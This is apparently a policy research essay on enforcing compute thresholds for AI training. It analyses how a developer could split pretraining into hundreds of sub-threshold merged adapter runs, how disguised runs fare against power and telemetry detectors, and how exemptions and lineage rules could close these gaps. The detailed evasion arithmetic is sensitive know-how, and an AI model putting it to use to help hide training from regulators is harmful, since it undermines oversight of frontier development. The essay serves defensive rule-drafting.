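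Cloud companies already record these hours to bill their customers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 monitoring and enforcement mechanisms by readiness and classes billing records as usable today. However, each company has records only for its own customers, and nobody bills a developer for using its own data center. Counting operations on the chip would be more exact. The H100 already has suitable counters, but they were meant for debugging and are easy to tamper with. Ansari cites an estimate that secure on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

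*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a MIRI report, describes how inspectors could check a data center's use of its chips. The operator lists what the chips did, and inspectors verify as much of the list as they can. The operator then has to show that the unverified hours are too few for a banned training run. But if a developer pretrains a model by training a series of adapters and merging each one into it, every hour could pass as permitted adapter training. The operator would therefore have to list which model each hour was spent on, as well as the kind of work.

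A power meter is a poor substitute for such accounts. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured A100s to find how much undeclared computation a power reading could not rule out. In the worst case, it was 116% of what the machine could do in the same period using the declared number format. (The figure can exceed 100% because chips run some formats faster than others.) It fell to 5.9% under the tightest restrictions, with inspectors able to rerun the declared work.

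### Detecting training from power

Power readings are more useful for finding out whether chips are training at all. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (October 2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham rely on a rhythm in large training runs. About once a second, the chips switch between computing, which takes a lot of power, and exchanging gradients, which takes less. The rhythm drifts as hardware slows down or speeds up, so they track it with a method borrowed from sonar.

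The method was tested on simulated five-minute power traces. In half of them, one large training run took 90% of the computing load, while four small training runs and four fine-tunes shared the rest. In the other half, the small jobs stayed but inference (ordinary use of a finished model) replaced the large run. When the meter took at least two readings a second, the method detected at least 96% of the large runs and raised false alarms in 1% of the traces without one.

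Kimpson and colleagues also simulated eight ways of disguising a run. The most effective one escaped detection in 73% of five-minute windows, but over a whole day the method caught 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. In a small training experiment, this disguise required 93% more compute to reach the same loss.

In this design, the small fine-tunes are part of the background. Each takes 1.25% of the computing load, and they appear in the traces with and without a large run, so the alarm threshold already allows for them. The detector could pick up an adapter run that filled most of a data center, because fine-tuning in the simulation has the same two-part rhythm as other training, usually a little slower, and the tracker searches that range as well. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that where a facility may do some fine-tuning, the detector would pick that up too,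 and that an inspector could not tell from the rhythm how large the run was or which run it belonged to.

If each of the 12 adapter runs took up most of a facility, an inspector might therefore notice all of them without learning whether they belonged together. The method also responds to any load with a similar rhythm. In a separate test, classifiers built on the same kind of signal labelled five non-training loads as training at least 97% of the time. The detection rates still need to be confirmed with measurements from a real data center.

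Sensors closer to the chip give similar results on real hardware. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 and recorded 17 language models during inference, full fine-tuning and LoRA training, along with 25 other computing tasks. Five seconds of data was enough to tell training, inference and other computing apart with 97% accuracy. For *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine standard readings from the chips' own software, including power, temperature and memory used. They identified training with 98.2% accuracy across nine GPU models, in a dataset that included 42 LoRA runs.

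Both studies count LoRA as training, so their classifiers could help find undeclared adapter runs but were not built to separate them from full training. In each study, the hardest disguise to detect used LoRA. Gargiulo and Kulp found that training is easiest to recognize by the optimizer's update, and LoRA's update is brief because it changes few numbers. Their classifier detected disguised LoRA training 48% to 88% of the time when it had not seen that disguise before. Adding a rule that looked for the brief update raised this to at least 98%.

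ReLoRA's adapter stage should leave a similarly short trace. GaLore also recalculates its projection at regular intervals, which is slow. These regular pauses might be recognizable in a power trace, but inspectors would need recordings of real GaLore runs to know.

### Memory and traffic between chips

Low memory use can suggest that a developer is using a low-rank method, because ReLoRA and GaLore both shrink the optimizer state. But an inspector can infer little from it about the size of the run, and the saving is hard to see on big clusters. They also can't detect a ReLoRA restart from total memory use, because the restart sets most of the optimizer's numbers to zero without freeing the space they take up.

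An inspector could learn more from the contents of the optimizer state than from its size. A fresh adapter run normally starts with running averages of zero. ReLoRA keeps the largest 1% of these averages when it restarts, and LoRA-the-Explorer's workers keep all of theirs after a merge. If a supposedly new run starts with nonzero averages, it must have inherited them from earlier training. That would be strong evidence of a continuous process, although averages of zero would not prove that the run was new.

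Traffic between chips depends on how the developer divides the work. When several groups of chips train copies of the same model, they exchange gradients. For a 4,096-wide square matrix, a rank-256 adapter has 12.5% as many gradients to exchange as ordinary training. GaLore at rank 1,024 has 25% as many if the software compresses the gradients before combining them, and 100% if it combines them first. If the developer instead divides one model's layers among the chips, the chips send each other the layers' outputs, which are the same size as in ordinary training.

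Scher and Thiergart consider limits on traffic between groups of chips one of the more promising near-term measures. Each group would have, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside the group and slow ones to the outside. The slow connections would be enough to send text to users but not to coordinate a large training run. Inspectors could check the cabling without seeing any code, and Scher and Thiergart estimate that the measure would take less than a year to develop. Its main weakness is that advances in distributed training could make large runs possible over slow connections.

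The limits would help less against the merged series, because one group of 128 H100s could train all 12 adapters in about ten days without outside help. But the series requires transferring weights from each run to the next, so the developer would load a different starting model each time, the result of the previous merge, while the 12 customers would all load the same public model. An inspector would have to identify the files to see this difference, since the volume of data is the same in both cases.

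### Weight snapshots and training records

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to identify them. The proposal works as follows:

1. Governments keep a register of who owns each specialized AI chip.
2. At random moments, each chip's built-in software copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. The developer stores the copy, while the chip or a trusted server keeps a hash, a short fingerprint that practically no other data would produce.
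3. The developer keeps a record of every training run, with the settings, the random seed, the data in order and regular checkpoints.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random, check them for tampering and read their hashes.
5. For each hash, the developer must produce the matching weights and the record of the run that led to them.
6. A computer that both sides trust repeats short stretches of the run, from one checkpoint to the next, and tests whether the results agree closely enough.

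Inspectors can check a training record without repeating the whole run, and a trusted computer can report the outcome without revealing the developer's data. In principle this works for both ReLoRA and GaLore. A ReLoRA record would need to include the time of each merge, the starting values of each adapter and the optimizer entries kept after each restart. A GaLore record would need to include the projection in use at each checkpoint and the steps at which it changed.

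The number of inspections needed depends on the size of the run that inspectors want to catch. Shavit calculates that inspectors would have to examine about 24,300 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run the size of GPT-3's (3.14 × 10²³ FLOP) among 100,000 H100s, assuming that each chip logs a snapshot every ten days on average. By the same formula, they would need about 76,000 inspections a year for the treaty's post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP. The monitored threshold of 10²² FLOP would require about 760,000, which would mean examining every chip more than seven times a year. Strictly, the 90% chance applies only to runs at least twice as large as the chosen size, because a snapshot taken before a run passes the limit is not evidence of a violation.

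The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would initially give inspectors continuous physical access to chips in monitored facilities, so they would not have to depend on occasional samples. The inspectors' first task would be to distinguish training from inference.

### What Shavit's theorem covers

Shavit also proved that a developer cannot lower the chance of detection by spreading a run over more chips and using each for less time. The total chip-time stays the same, so the expected number of snapshots does too, but they end up on more chips. For example, take a run that needs 300 chip-days, in a stock of 1,000 chips from which inspectors later examine 100:

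| | 10 chips for 30 days | 300 chips for 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| Expected snapshots | 30 | 30 |
| Chips with at least one snapshot | 9.5 | 28.5 |
| Chance that inspectors find one | 62% | 94% |

The theorem also applies if one set of chips does the first half of the run and another set does the second, so moving a partly trained model to new hardware after each merge would not make its snapshots harder to find. Using fewer chips for longer does lower the chance of detection, but by less than 5% in Shavit's calculations.

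But the theorem assumes that any snapshot inspectors find from the run is evidence of a violation. In the merged series, each snapshot would match a truthful record of a permitted run of 9 × 10²¹ FLOP. On 1,000 H100s, the whole series would leave about 125 snapshots, and inspectors could find dozens without seeing a violation unless they connected the records. The theorem covers splitting a run across chips but not splitting it into runs that the law counts separately.

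Shavit considers a version of that second problem, in which a long run is reported as many shorter ones, each starting where the last one ended. Shavit suggests requiring every run to begin from random weights generated by a known procedure from a short seed, so that inspectors could check that the starting weights were untrained. This would work for pretraining, including a GaLore run, but it would rule out all fine-tuning, including adapter training, because fine-tuning starts from a trained model. A rule that allows adapters would also have to accept a declared earlier model, with its own record, as a starting point.

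Small runs need records too because, as Shavit points out, an inspector who finds a snapshot without a matching record can't tell whether it came from a small run or a large one. Exempting adapter runs from record-keeping would therefore weaken the checks on every other kind of training.

### Later work on checking records

Nobody has yet shown that the checking step is secure. Shavit built on Proof-of-Learning, an earlier scheme in which developers save checkpoints to prove that they trained a model, but researchers had already found ways to defeat it. Shavit's task is harder, since the developer knows the true record and may be willing to use more compute to fake one than the original run took. Scher and Thiergart adopt the method of repeating parts of a run and estimate that it needs one to five years of development, though they think developers could start keeping the records within a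 year. Ansari places cryptographic proof of training among the least mature mechanisms, though it is also among those a treaty would need most.

Computing time is another obstacle. *SciCheck* (2026), a recent system for verifying claims about training, needed 1.7 to 2.3 times as much computing time as retraining the model, in tests on networks with 300,000 parameters. Much of that went into a full-length reference run. Recording one pass through the data at a time took 5 to 17 times less storage than keeping every checkpoint until verification, as Proof-of-Learning does. A regulator could hardly do this much computing for a large language model, so inspectors would probably have to check selected stretches of training, as Shavit proposed, and accept less certainty.

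### Watching the weights change in memory

A monitor beside the chip could compare the weights over time, whereas a snapshot records them at a single moment. Scher and Thiergart discuss a secure processor that would share a tamper-proof enclosure with the chip. It could log the contents of the chip's memory and compare them with what the operator had declared. They rate the feasibility of such mechanisms as medium and estimate two to five years of development, although they think a version for existing chips could be designed and tested in under two. The monitor would have access to model weights, which may be among a country's most closely guarded secrets, so all sides would have to trust it.

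A monitor that watched only the base model could mistake adapter training for inference. The weights normally stay the same during inference, and the large matrices also stay the same during adapter training, when only the adapter changes. In ReLoRA, the embeddings and normalization layers also change slightly and continually, and all the adapted matrices change suddenly at each merge. GaLore changes the full matrices at every step, as ordinary training does.

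The most direct physical sign of a merged series of adapters is probably a base model whose weights change suddenly and repeatedly while training continues. The developer's 12 adapters would cause 12 such changes. A customer who trained one adapter would cause one at most, and none if the adapter stayed in a separate file. But loading an unrelated model also replaces all the weights at once, so the monitor would have to compare the old weights with the new ones.

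Weight changes may also become a less reliable sign of training. *Mutable Inference* (2026) describes a chip design for models that keep learning while people use them. The chip stores several versions of a layer's weights and updates them during inference, using the same kinds of optimizer as ordinary training. If such models became common, inspectors would have to measure how much the weights were changing and in what way.

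### Lineage checks

A lineage check traces each run's starting weights to their source. Suppose developers had to declare hashes of each run's starting and final weights. In the merged series, each run's final hash would match the next run's starting hash, forming a chain of 12 runs. The 12 customers' runs would all start from the public model's hash, so they would not form a chain. An official could then add up the compute used across the merged series.

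Scher and Thiergart describe secure audit trails that could show whether one model is a derivative of another with only a few changes. They report some early attempts to build them, but the underlying hardware and software are not yet secure enough for use between rival countries. They also suggest limiting how much a model may change between evaluation and release. For a series of merged updates, an inspector would have to measure that change from the original model as well as from the latest version, because many small changes can add up to a large one.

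An inspector could also check the weights, because the rank of a sum of updates can't exceed the sum of their ranks. The table gives the highest possible rank of the difference between two versions of a matrix of width 4,096, assuming that the customers also merge their adapters.

| Versions compared | Merged series | Unrelated adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Original and first | 256 | 256 |
| First and second | 256 | 512 |
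| First and twelfth | 2,816 | 512 |
| Original and twelfth | 3,072 | 256 |

Each version in the series differs from the next by a single adapter, but these changes accumulate, and the twelfth version differs from the original in up to three quarters of all possible directions. Lialin and colleagues saw this kind of build-up in the singular values of a ReLoRA model, but they were studying how well the method trains. None of the detection studies here used it to work out which models descended from which.

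In practice, storing merged weights at limited precision adds small rounding errors in every direction, so an inspector would have to decide which singular values of the weight change were large enough to count. A high rank also doesn't prove that anyone merged adapters, since ordinary fine-tuning changes a model in many directions too. With GaLore at rank 1,024 and a new projection every 200 steps, checkpoints more than about 800 steps apart could differ in every direction, just like those from ordinary training. Rank also doesn't show how much compute was used, so the inspector would still have to get that from the records.

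An inspector could expose a false declaration by repeating part of a training run. If a developer falsely claimed that the seventh adapter had started from the public model, the inspector could train from that model on the declared data, and the result should not match the developer's next checkpoint. This check depends on the same unproven methods as the rest of Shavit's proposal, but the inspector would need to repeat only the first stretch of each run.

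An inspector could not tell from a complete chain alone whether one developer planned the whole series or 12 strangers built on one another's public models. Identity checks on cloud customers would help, and Ansari considers them feasible in the near term, though coordination between providers is difficult. Training records could also help by showing whether the runs used successive parts of one shuffled dataset and whether settings carried over from each run to the next.

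## Ways to write an adapter exemption, tested against the methods

Even with perfect training records, no one could tell which training is exempt unless the law defined it. A drafter could base the definition on the method's name, the share of parameters trained, the rank of the update, whether the base model stays frozen, the FLOP used in each run, or the FLOP used across the whole lineage. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), an article about people who modify other companies' models, suggests that such a test should track risk, be easy to measure, be hard to game, and not cover too many people. None of the six options meets all of these criteria alone.

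### Six tests and five kinds of training

To compare the tests, suppose that training is exempt if:

1. **Name:** the developer uses LoRA or a similar low-rank method.
2. **Share:** the developer trains less than 10% of the model's parameters at any one time.
3. **Rank:** no single update has a rank above a quarter of the matrix's width.
4. **Frozen base:** the base stays frozen and the adapter stays in a separate file.
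5. **Run:** the run takes at most 10²² FLOP.
6. **Lineage:** all the training behind the model, including the base, takes at most 10²² FLOP.

The 10²² figure is the draft treaty's monitored threshold, and the other limits are illustrations. The ordinary fine-tune in the table trains a LoRA adapter on 100 million tokens for a published model with 70 billion parameters. The other rows are for pretraining a new model of that size on 2.4 trillion tokens, with ranks of at most a quarter of the width. The ReLoRA row covers only the adapter stage, after any warm start.

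| Exempt under each test? | Name | Share | Rank | Frozen base | Run | Lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA fine-tune | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| ReLoRA | yes | yes | yes | no | yes, if each adapter is a run | no |
| GaLore | unclear | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Parallel merged adapters | yes | yes | yes | no | yes, if each adapter is a run | no |
| Factorized pretraining | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |

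A method's name is the weakest test for an exemption. GaLore's full name includes "low-rank", and factorized models are literally low-rank, so a developer could argue that either is "similar" to LoRA. A stricter list of approved names would soon be out of date. In *LoFT*, Tastan and colleagues present an adapter method designed to behave like full fine-tuning, and report that it substantially narrows the gap between adapters and full fine-tuning. Such a method would keep the exemption even though it has less of the weakness that made adapters seem safe to exempt.

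The share test favours large models, the opposite of what a drafter would want. When Lialin and colleagues used ReLoRA on a 60-million-parameter model, they trained 43 million parameters at a time, or 72%. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, they trained 250 million, or 19%. The share falls because they kept the rank at 128 while the matrices grew, and because the embeddings, which ReLoRA trains in full, make up less of a large model. At a width of 8,192, rank-128 adapters have about 3% as many parameters as the matrices they adapt. A 10% limit would therefore regulate the 60-million-parameter experiment but exempt the 70-billion-parameter run.

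Parallel adapters pass the share test only because it measures each worker's adapter separately. In a square matrix of width 8,192, 32 adapters of rank 256 are just enough to cover every direction. Each has 6.25% as many numbers as the matrix, but together they have twice as many. Any set of adapters whose ranks add up to the width has the same total, whether the developer trains them in parallel or in sequence.

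The rank test has a similar problem, because ReLoRA and GaLore make small changes that add up to a large one. A drafter could respond by limiting the rank of the total change, from the first step to the last. This would cover both methods, but it has an odd result for factorized models. If each matrix is a product BA of rank r, the difference between its first and last versions has a rank of at most 2r, however long the training lasts. With r at an eighth of the width, a factorized model could go through its entire pretraining without exceeding a limit of a quarter. (The table says "unclear" because an official could also treat B and A as two ordinary matrices, each of which the developer trains in full.)

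If the developer's records were missing, officials would also have to measure rank in the finished weights. This may be possible, since *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* found that the two methods leave very different patterns of singular values in the weights. But ReLoRA's restarts make its pattern more like that of full training, so the check would work less well on ReLoRA than on ordinary adapters, which need checking less.

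Requiring a frozen base and a separate adapter is the only test in the table that exempts ordinary fine-tuning and none of the pretraining methods. It still needs a definition of "base model". Otherwise, a developer could freeze a matrix of random numbers and train one very large adapter on top of it, which would amount to pretraining. If the adapter's rank were half the matrix's width, the adapter would contain as many numbers as the matrix, and by the Thinking Machines formula training would take 5n² multiply-adds per token instead of the usual 3n². Single adapters also did badly from random weights in the ReLoRA experiments, though at much lower ranks. A drafter can easily close this loophole by requiring a base that somebody has already pretrained and published.

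The lineage test regulates even the harmless fine-tune. The fine-tune takes about 2.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, but the base model might have taken 10²⁴, so a cumulative count that includes the base is over the limit before the hobbyist starts. No adapter on a large model could be exempt. A workable version would add up only the training done on top of the published base model. The examples below use this version.

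### A 70-billion-parameter run in 611 pieces

The two compute tests differ most when a developer divides the work. Ordinary training of the 70-billion-parameter model takes

6 × 70 × 10⁹ × 2.4 × 10¹² ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

If adapters do all the training, the weight gradients of the frozen matrices drop out, and the count becomes

4 × 70 × 10⁹ × 2.4 × 10¹² ≈ 6.7 × 10²³ FLOP.

This is a lower bound. With rank-128 adapters on matrices of width 8,192, the real figure would be nearer 7.0 × 10²³.

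Suppose the developer merges every 5,000 steps, as Lialin and colleagues did in their smaller models, and uses the 786,000-token batches from their 1.3-billion-parameter run. Each adapter then trains on 3.9 billion tokens and takes about 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Training on all 2.4 trillion tokens requires 611 adapters.

| | One ordinary run | 611 merged adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Total FLOP | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 6.7 × 10²³ |
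| FLOP in the largest run | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| Runs above a per-run limit of 10²² | 1 | 0 |
| When a cumulative limit of 10²² is passed | 1% of the way through | during the 10th adapter |

Each adapter uses only about a ninth of the allowance, so a per-run limit would record none of them. The total recorded under a cumulative limit would be 67 times too high.

The result doesn't depend much on the settings. A developer would probably use larger batches for a model of this size. At 4 million tokens per step, the run would use 120 adapters of 5.6 × 10²¹ FLOP each, all still below the limit. The developer would have to merge more often than every 5,000 steps to stay under it only if batches exceeded about 7 million tokens. On 1,000 H100s, at the speed assumed for the treaty, the original 611 adapters would take about 18 minutes each and the whole series about eight days.

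Nobody has shown that this would produce a good model. A warm start on the first third of the tokens, as in the best ReLoRA run, would alone take 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP, far above the per-run limit.

But the developer could divide the warm start too. Engineers routinely stop ordinary training at a checkpoint and resume it later with the same optimizer state, which need not harm the model. A per-run limit with no rule for adding runs together is therefore weak even without adapters. Adapters make the division easier to excuse, because each merge gives the developer a plausible point to say that one project ended and another began.

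### How banking law treats divided transactions

American banking law has prohibited this kind of division since 1986. Banks must report cash deposits over $10,000. Federal Criminal Defense Advocates' *31 U.S. Code § 5324*, a law firm's guide, describes "smurfing" as the standard way to avoid the report. The customer breaks a large deposit into smaller ones, so someone with $45,000 in cash might make five deposits of $9,000.

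The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* makes it a crime to structure transactions "for the purpose of evading" the reporting rules. Because the crime depends on purpose, a shopkeeper who deposits $9,000 of takings every evening has done nothing wrong, but the customer with $45,000 may have committed a crime even if the money was honestly earned. The ban also covers attempts, people who assist, and anyone who causes a bank to leave out a report or file a false one. The maximum prison sentence is five years, or ten if the offender breaks another federal law at the same time or the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

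The next section of the U.S. Code addresses a related problem with a rule that applies regardless of purpose. A bank that sells cashier's checks for cash has to verify the buyer's identity if a transaction, "or group of such contemporaneous transactions", totals $3,000 or more.

A compute law could copy either approach, though training runs aren't quite like bank deposits. A deposit has a definite amount and date, but people can disagree about where a training run begins and ends. Banks also report on their customers, while a developer with its own data center would be reporting on itself. And it would often be harder to prove that a developer was trying to evade the law, because merging and restarting are part of the published ReLoRA method, and the developer could truthfully say it was following that method.

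### Structuring applied to compute

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud companies identify large customers, keep records of their usage and help regulators check compliance, much as banks do. It warns that a customer might split a training run among several data centers or companies to stay below a threshold. One company can detect this fairly easily across its own data centers. Detecting it across several companies would require them to share customer information, which raises problems of confidentiality and possibly competition law.

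Heim and colleagues argue that a well-chosen threshold would itself discourage splitting. If the threshold is slightly above the largest existing models and the next generation needs ten times as much compute, a developer would have to spread the work over more than ten providers. Few companies have enough chips for even one provider's share, and using all of them without being noticed would be harder still.

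This is a good argument about work split among providers, but it doesn't apply to a series of merged adapters. The 611 adapters run one after another, so a single provider with 1,000 chips is enough. A larger model would need more merges or more time, but not more providers.

They also suggest that providers estimate how fast a customer can compute as well as how much computing it has done, which fits the merged series better. This is specifically meant to catch people who train part of a model on one account and continue on another. In the example, a customer with 1,000 H100s could reach 10²² FLOP in under three hours. The customer could not hide that capacity by calling each job small, and an official would know whom to ask for records. The rate can't show what the chips were doing, though, and a company that runs a popular chatbot could have just as many.

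*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) uses the term "compute structuring" for splitting a training run into parallel workloads at different providers. It concludes that this has become much more feasible because newer training methods need far less communication. The machines that trained INTELLECT-1 over the internet, for example, synchronized only once every 38 minutes. The paper describes the likelihood that anyone will try compute structuring as uncertain. LoRA-the-Explorer would suit this approach, but it worked well only with merges about every ten steps, which would produce a lot of conspicuous traffic between providers.

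### Weighing the remedies

Counting compute by lineage is the most direct way to handle a training run split into parts. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, propose a version of this for President Biden's executive order, which was revoked around the time the paper came out. To separate legitimate fine-tuning from "disguised model retraining", they would count fine-tuning toward the threshold once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, "in one instance or in the aggregate". The EU's one-third rule has no equivalent wording about aggregate fine-tuning.

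The 15% comes from a short calculation. Pistillo and Villalobos take a 2% fall in a model's loss as the smallest improvement that clearly stands out from random variation. They then use a scaling law in which the loss falls with compute raised to the power 0.15. The compute needed for a 2% improvement is

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

times the original amount, or 14.4% more, which they round up. For a base model that took 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit would be 1.5 × 10²³, and a developer merging adapters of 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP would pass it at about the 137th. A ReLoRA run from random weights would pass it early, because the adapter stage of the largest one took about one and a half times as much compute as its warm start.

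The calculation is less convincing as a measure of risk. It describes the effect of adding more general pretraining, whereas fine-tuning uses data chosen for a purpose. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge one exception, a method called UL2R, which greatly improved a model's performance using extra compute equal to 0.1% to 1% of its pretraining compute. The 15% limit works better for identifying retraining, its stated purpose, than for guaranteeing that smaller changes are minor.

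A second remedy is to end the exemption when the adapter is merged. An adapter would be exempt while it remained a separate file on a frozen, published base. Once the developer merged it, the combined model would come under the ordinary rules for training. This rule is easy to explain and needs no FLOP count. Users could often keep the exemption by leaving their adapters unmerged, since, as Thinking Machines points out, one server can keep many adapters in memory and use them all with a single copy of the base.

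Developers could still get around a rule that covered only merging. Instead of merging the first adapter, a developer could freeze it, load it alongside the base and train a second adapter on top of both, with the same result. Each frozen adapter adds computation to the forward pass and the activation gradients. At rank 128 and width 8,192, about 48 of them add as much arithmetic as training the matrix outright. But the developer could avoid that extra computation by adding the frozen adapters together in memory and never saving the sum. The rule should therefore require each exempt adapter to start from the published base alone, with no earlier adapter active.

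It would also needlessly regulate the many hobbyists who merge an adapter just because a single file is easier to share. The merge adds no capability that the adapter didn't already provide. A drafter could avoid this by ending the exemption only when someone trains the merged model further.

A third remedy is a compute ceiling on exempt runs. It would cover a case that the merge rule misses, in which a developer trains one high-rank adapter on a trillion tokens and keeps it in a separate file. On a 70-billion-parameter base, that run would take at least 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP, so it would not be exempt under a ceiling of 10²² FLOP. The 611 adapters show that a ceiling on each run does little on its own, so the ceiling should apply to the total compute that a developer adds to one base.

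An intent clause modelled on the banking statute would be the hardest of these to enforce, for the reasons already given. It would be most useful against schemes nobody has thought of yet. It could also reach people who help, such as a consultant who plans how to divide the training or a cloud company that knowingly opens extra accounts. It would work best as a backup to an automatic rule for adding runs together. Officials could apply that rule to most cases and would have to prove purpose only when a developer had found a way around it.

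Each remedy needs a definition of "developer" that does not depend on company structure. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* warns that a company could set up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that the parent is not allowed to do. It suggests holding responsible whoever has ultimate economic authority over the work. Without such a definition, one owner could have each of 611 adapters trained by a separate company.

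### The case for an exemption

The best argument for exempting adapters is the number of people who would otherwise have to deal with the law. Pistillo and Villalobos counted more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models on Hugging Face at the end of 2024. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* reports that Microsoft's service for using and modifying OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 organizations to 18,000 during 2023. Compliance costs are hardest on small firms, and some would give up or ignore the law. A regulator with thousands of trivial cases also has less time for serious ones.

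The risk from each project also appears low. Fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as pretraining. Verified cases in which a modified model caused concrete harm are "surprisingly scarce", according to the same article, though it adds that the causal link is hard to prove. It recommends voluntary guidance for those who modify models, and rules for the original developers, before any direct regulation of modifiers.

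All of this supports leaving small projects alone, but a compute ceiling already does that. Within 10²² FLOP, someone could train an adapter for a 70-billion-parameter model on about 36 billion tokens, more than in the longest runs of Biderman and colleagues. A single H100 would need almost four months of continuous training to use that much compute. Heim and Koessler make the general point in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* that compute rises with cost, so a suitable threshold automatically spares start-ups and academics. An additional exemption for adapters would help only developers whose runs exceed the ceiling, and the argument for leaving small projects alone doesn't apply to them.

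Supporters of an exemption can fairly reply that small developers know whether they are using LoRA, but many have never calculated a FLOP total. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* also says that they may not always be able to. A method-based rule would let them see at once that they are exempt. A drafter could offer the same certainty by setting the limit in H100-hours, which appear on a cloud bill. At the treaty's assumed speed, 10²² FLOP is about 2,800 H100-hours, so the law could presume that any project below, say, 2,500 H100-hours is exempt, whatever method it uses.

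With or without an adapter exemption, compute thresholds can miss modifications that use little compute but matter a great deal. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* cites research in which most of the low-compute improvements studied raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and many raised them more than a twentyfold increase would have. The article proposes regulating anyone who knowingly makes a significant change to the safeguards of a regulated model, whether they use a $9 adapter or a large one.

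### The costs of counting by lineage

A company that did all of a model's training can easily add up the compute it used, but the total is much harder to work out for open models, which people download, modify and republish without saying exactly what they did. A developer who starts from such a model may have no way to find out how much compute went into it or which earlier version it came from.

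Researchers are trying to infer a model's ancestry from the model itself. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) found that evidence of a family relationship weakened with every round of fine-tuning, though it persisted over several generations. Those particular tests used image datasets, and several generations is far fewer than 611. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) assumes that every fine-tuned model has exactly one parent and that no intermediate version is missing. The second assumption would fail if a developer hid a series of merges by publishing only the last version.

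The law could require less than a full training history. EU food law requires each business to know who supplied a product and who received it, and *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* suggests a similar approach for AI. Someone who publishes a model for anyone to download can't list the recipients, but can record which model they started from, what training they did and roughly how much compute it took. If everyone did this, an official could trace a model's history back one developer at a time. For older models with no records, the compute count could start from the version the developer downloaded. This would leave out some earlier training, but that training took place before the rule existed.

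Counting only the training that each developer and its partners add would avoid holding the last developer responsible for everyone's training when several strangers have worked on a model. It would leave a gap when many unconnected people improve the same model, but that gap seems tolerable as long as their contributions are independent. Zhang and colleagues found that a model put through a long chain of separate fine-tunes forgets most of what the early ones taught it, and strangers have no common plan or dataset to prevent this. People who did coordinate would count as partners, although an official would have to find evidence that they had.

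Merging also makes it easy to miscount cumulative compute. Suppose two developers each spend 10²² FLOP on adapters for the same base, which took 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and a third person merges both adapters into it. Adding the two parents' cumulative totals gives 2.02 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the correct total is 1.02 × 10²⁴ because the base should be counted only once. With the 32 workers of LoRA-the-Explorer, the same mistake would count the compute behind the starting weights 32 times at the first merge and multiply the error at every later merge. A lineage rule should therefore add up the compute of individual training runs, counting each run once, rather than the totals of finished models.
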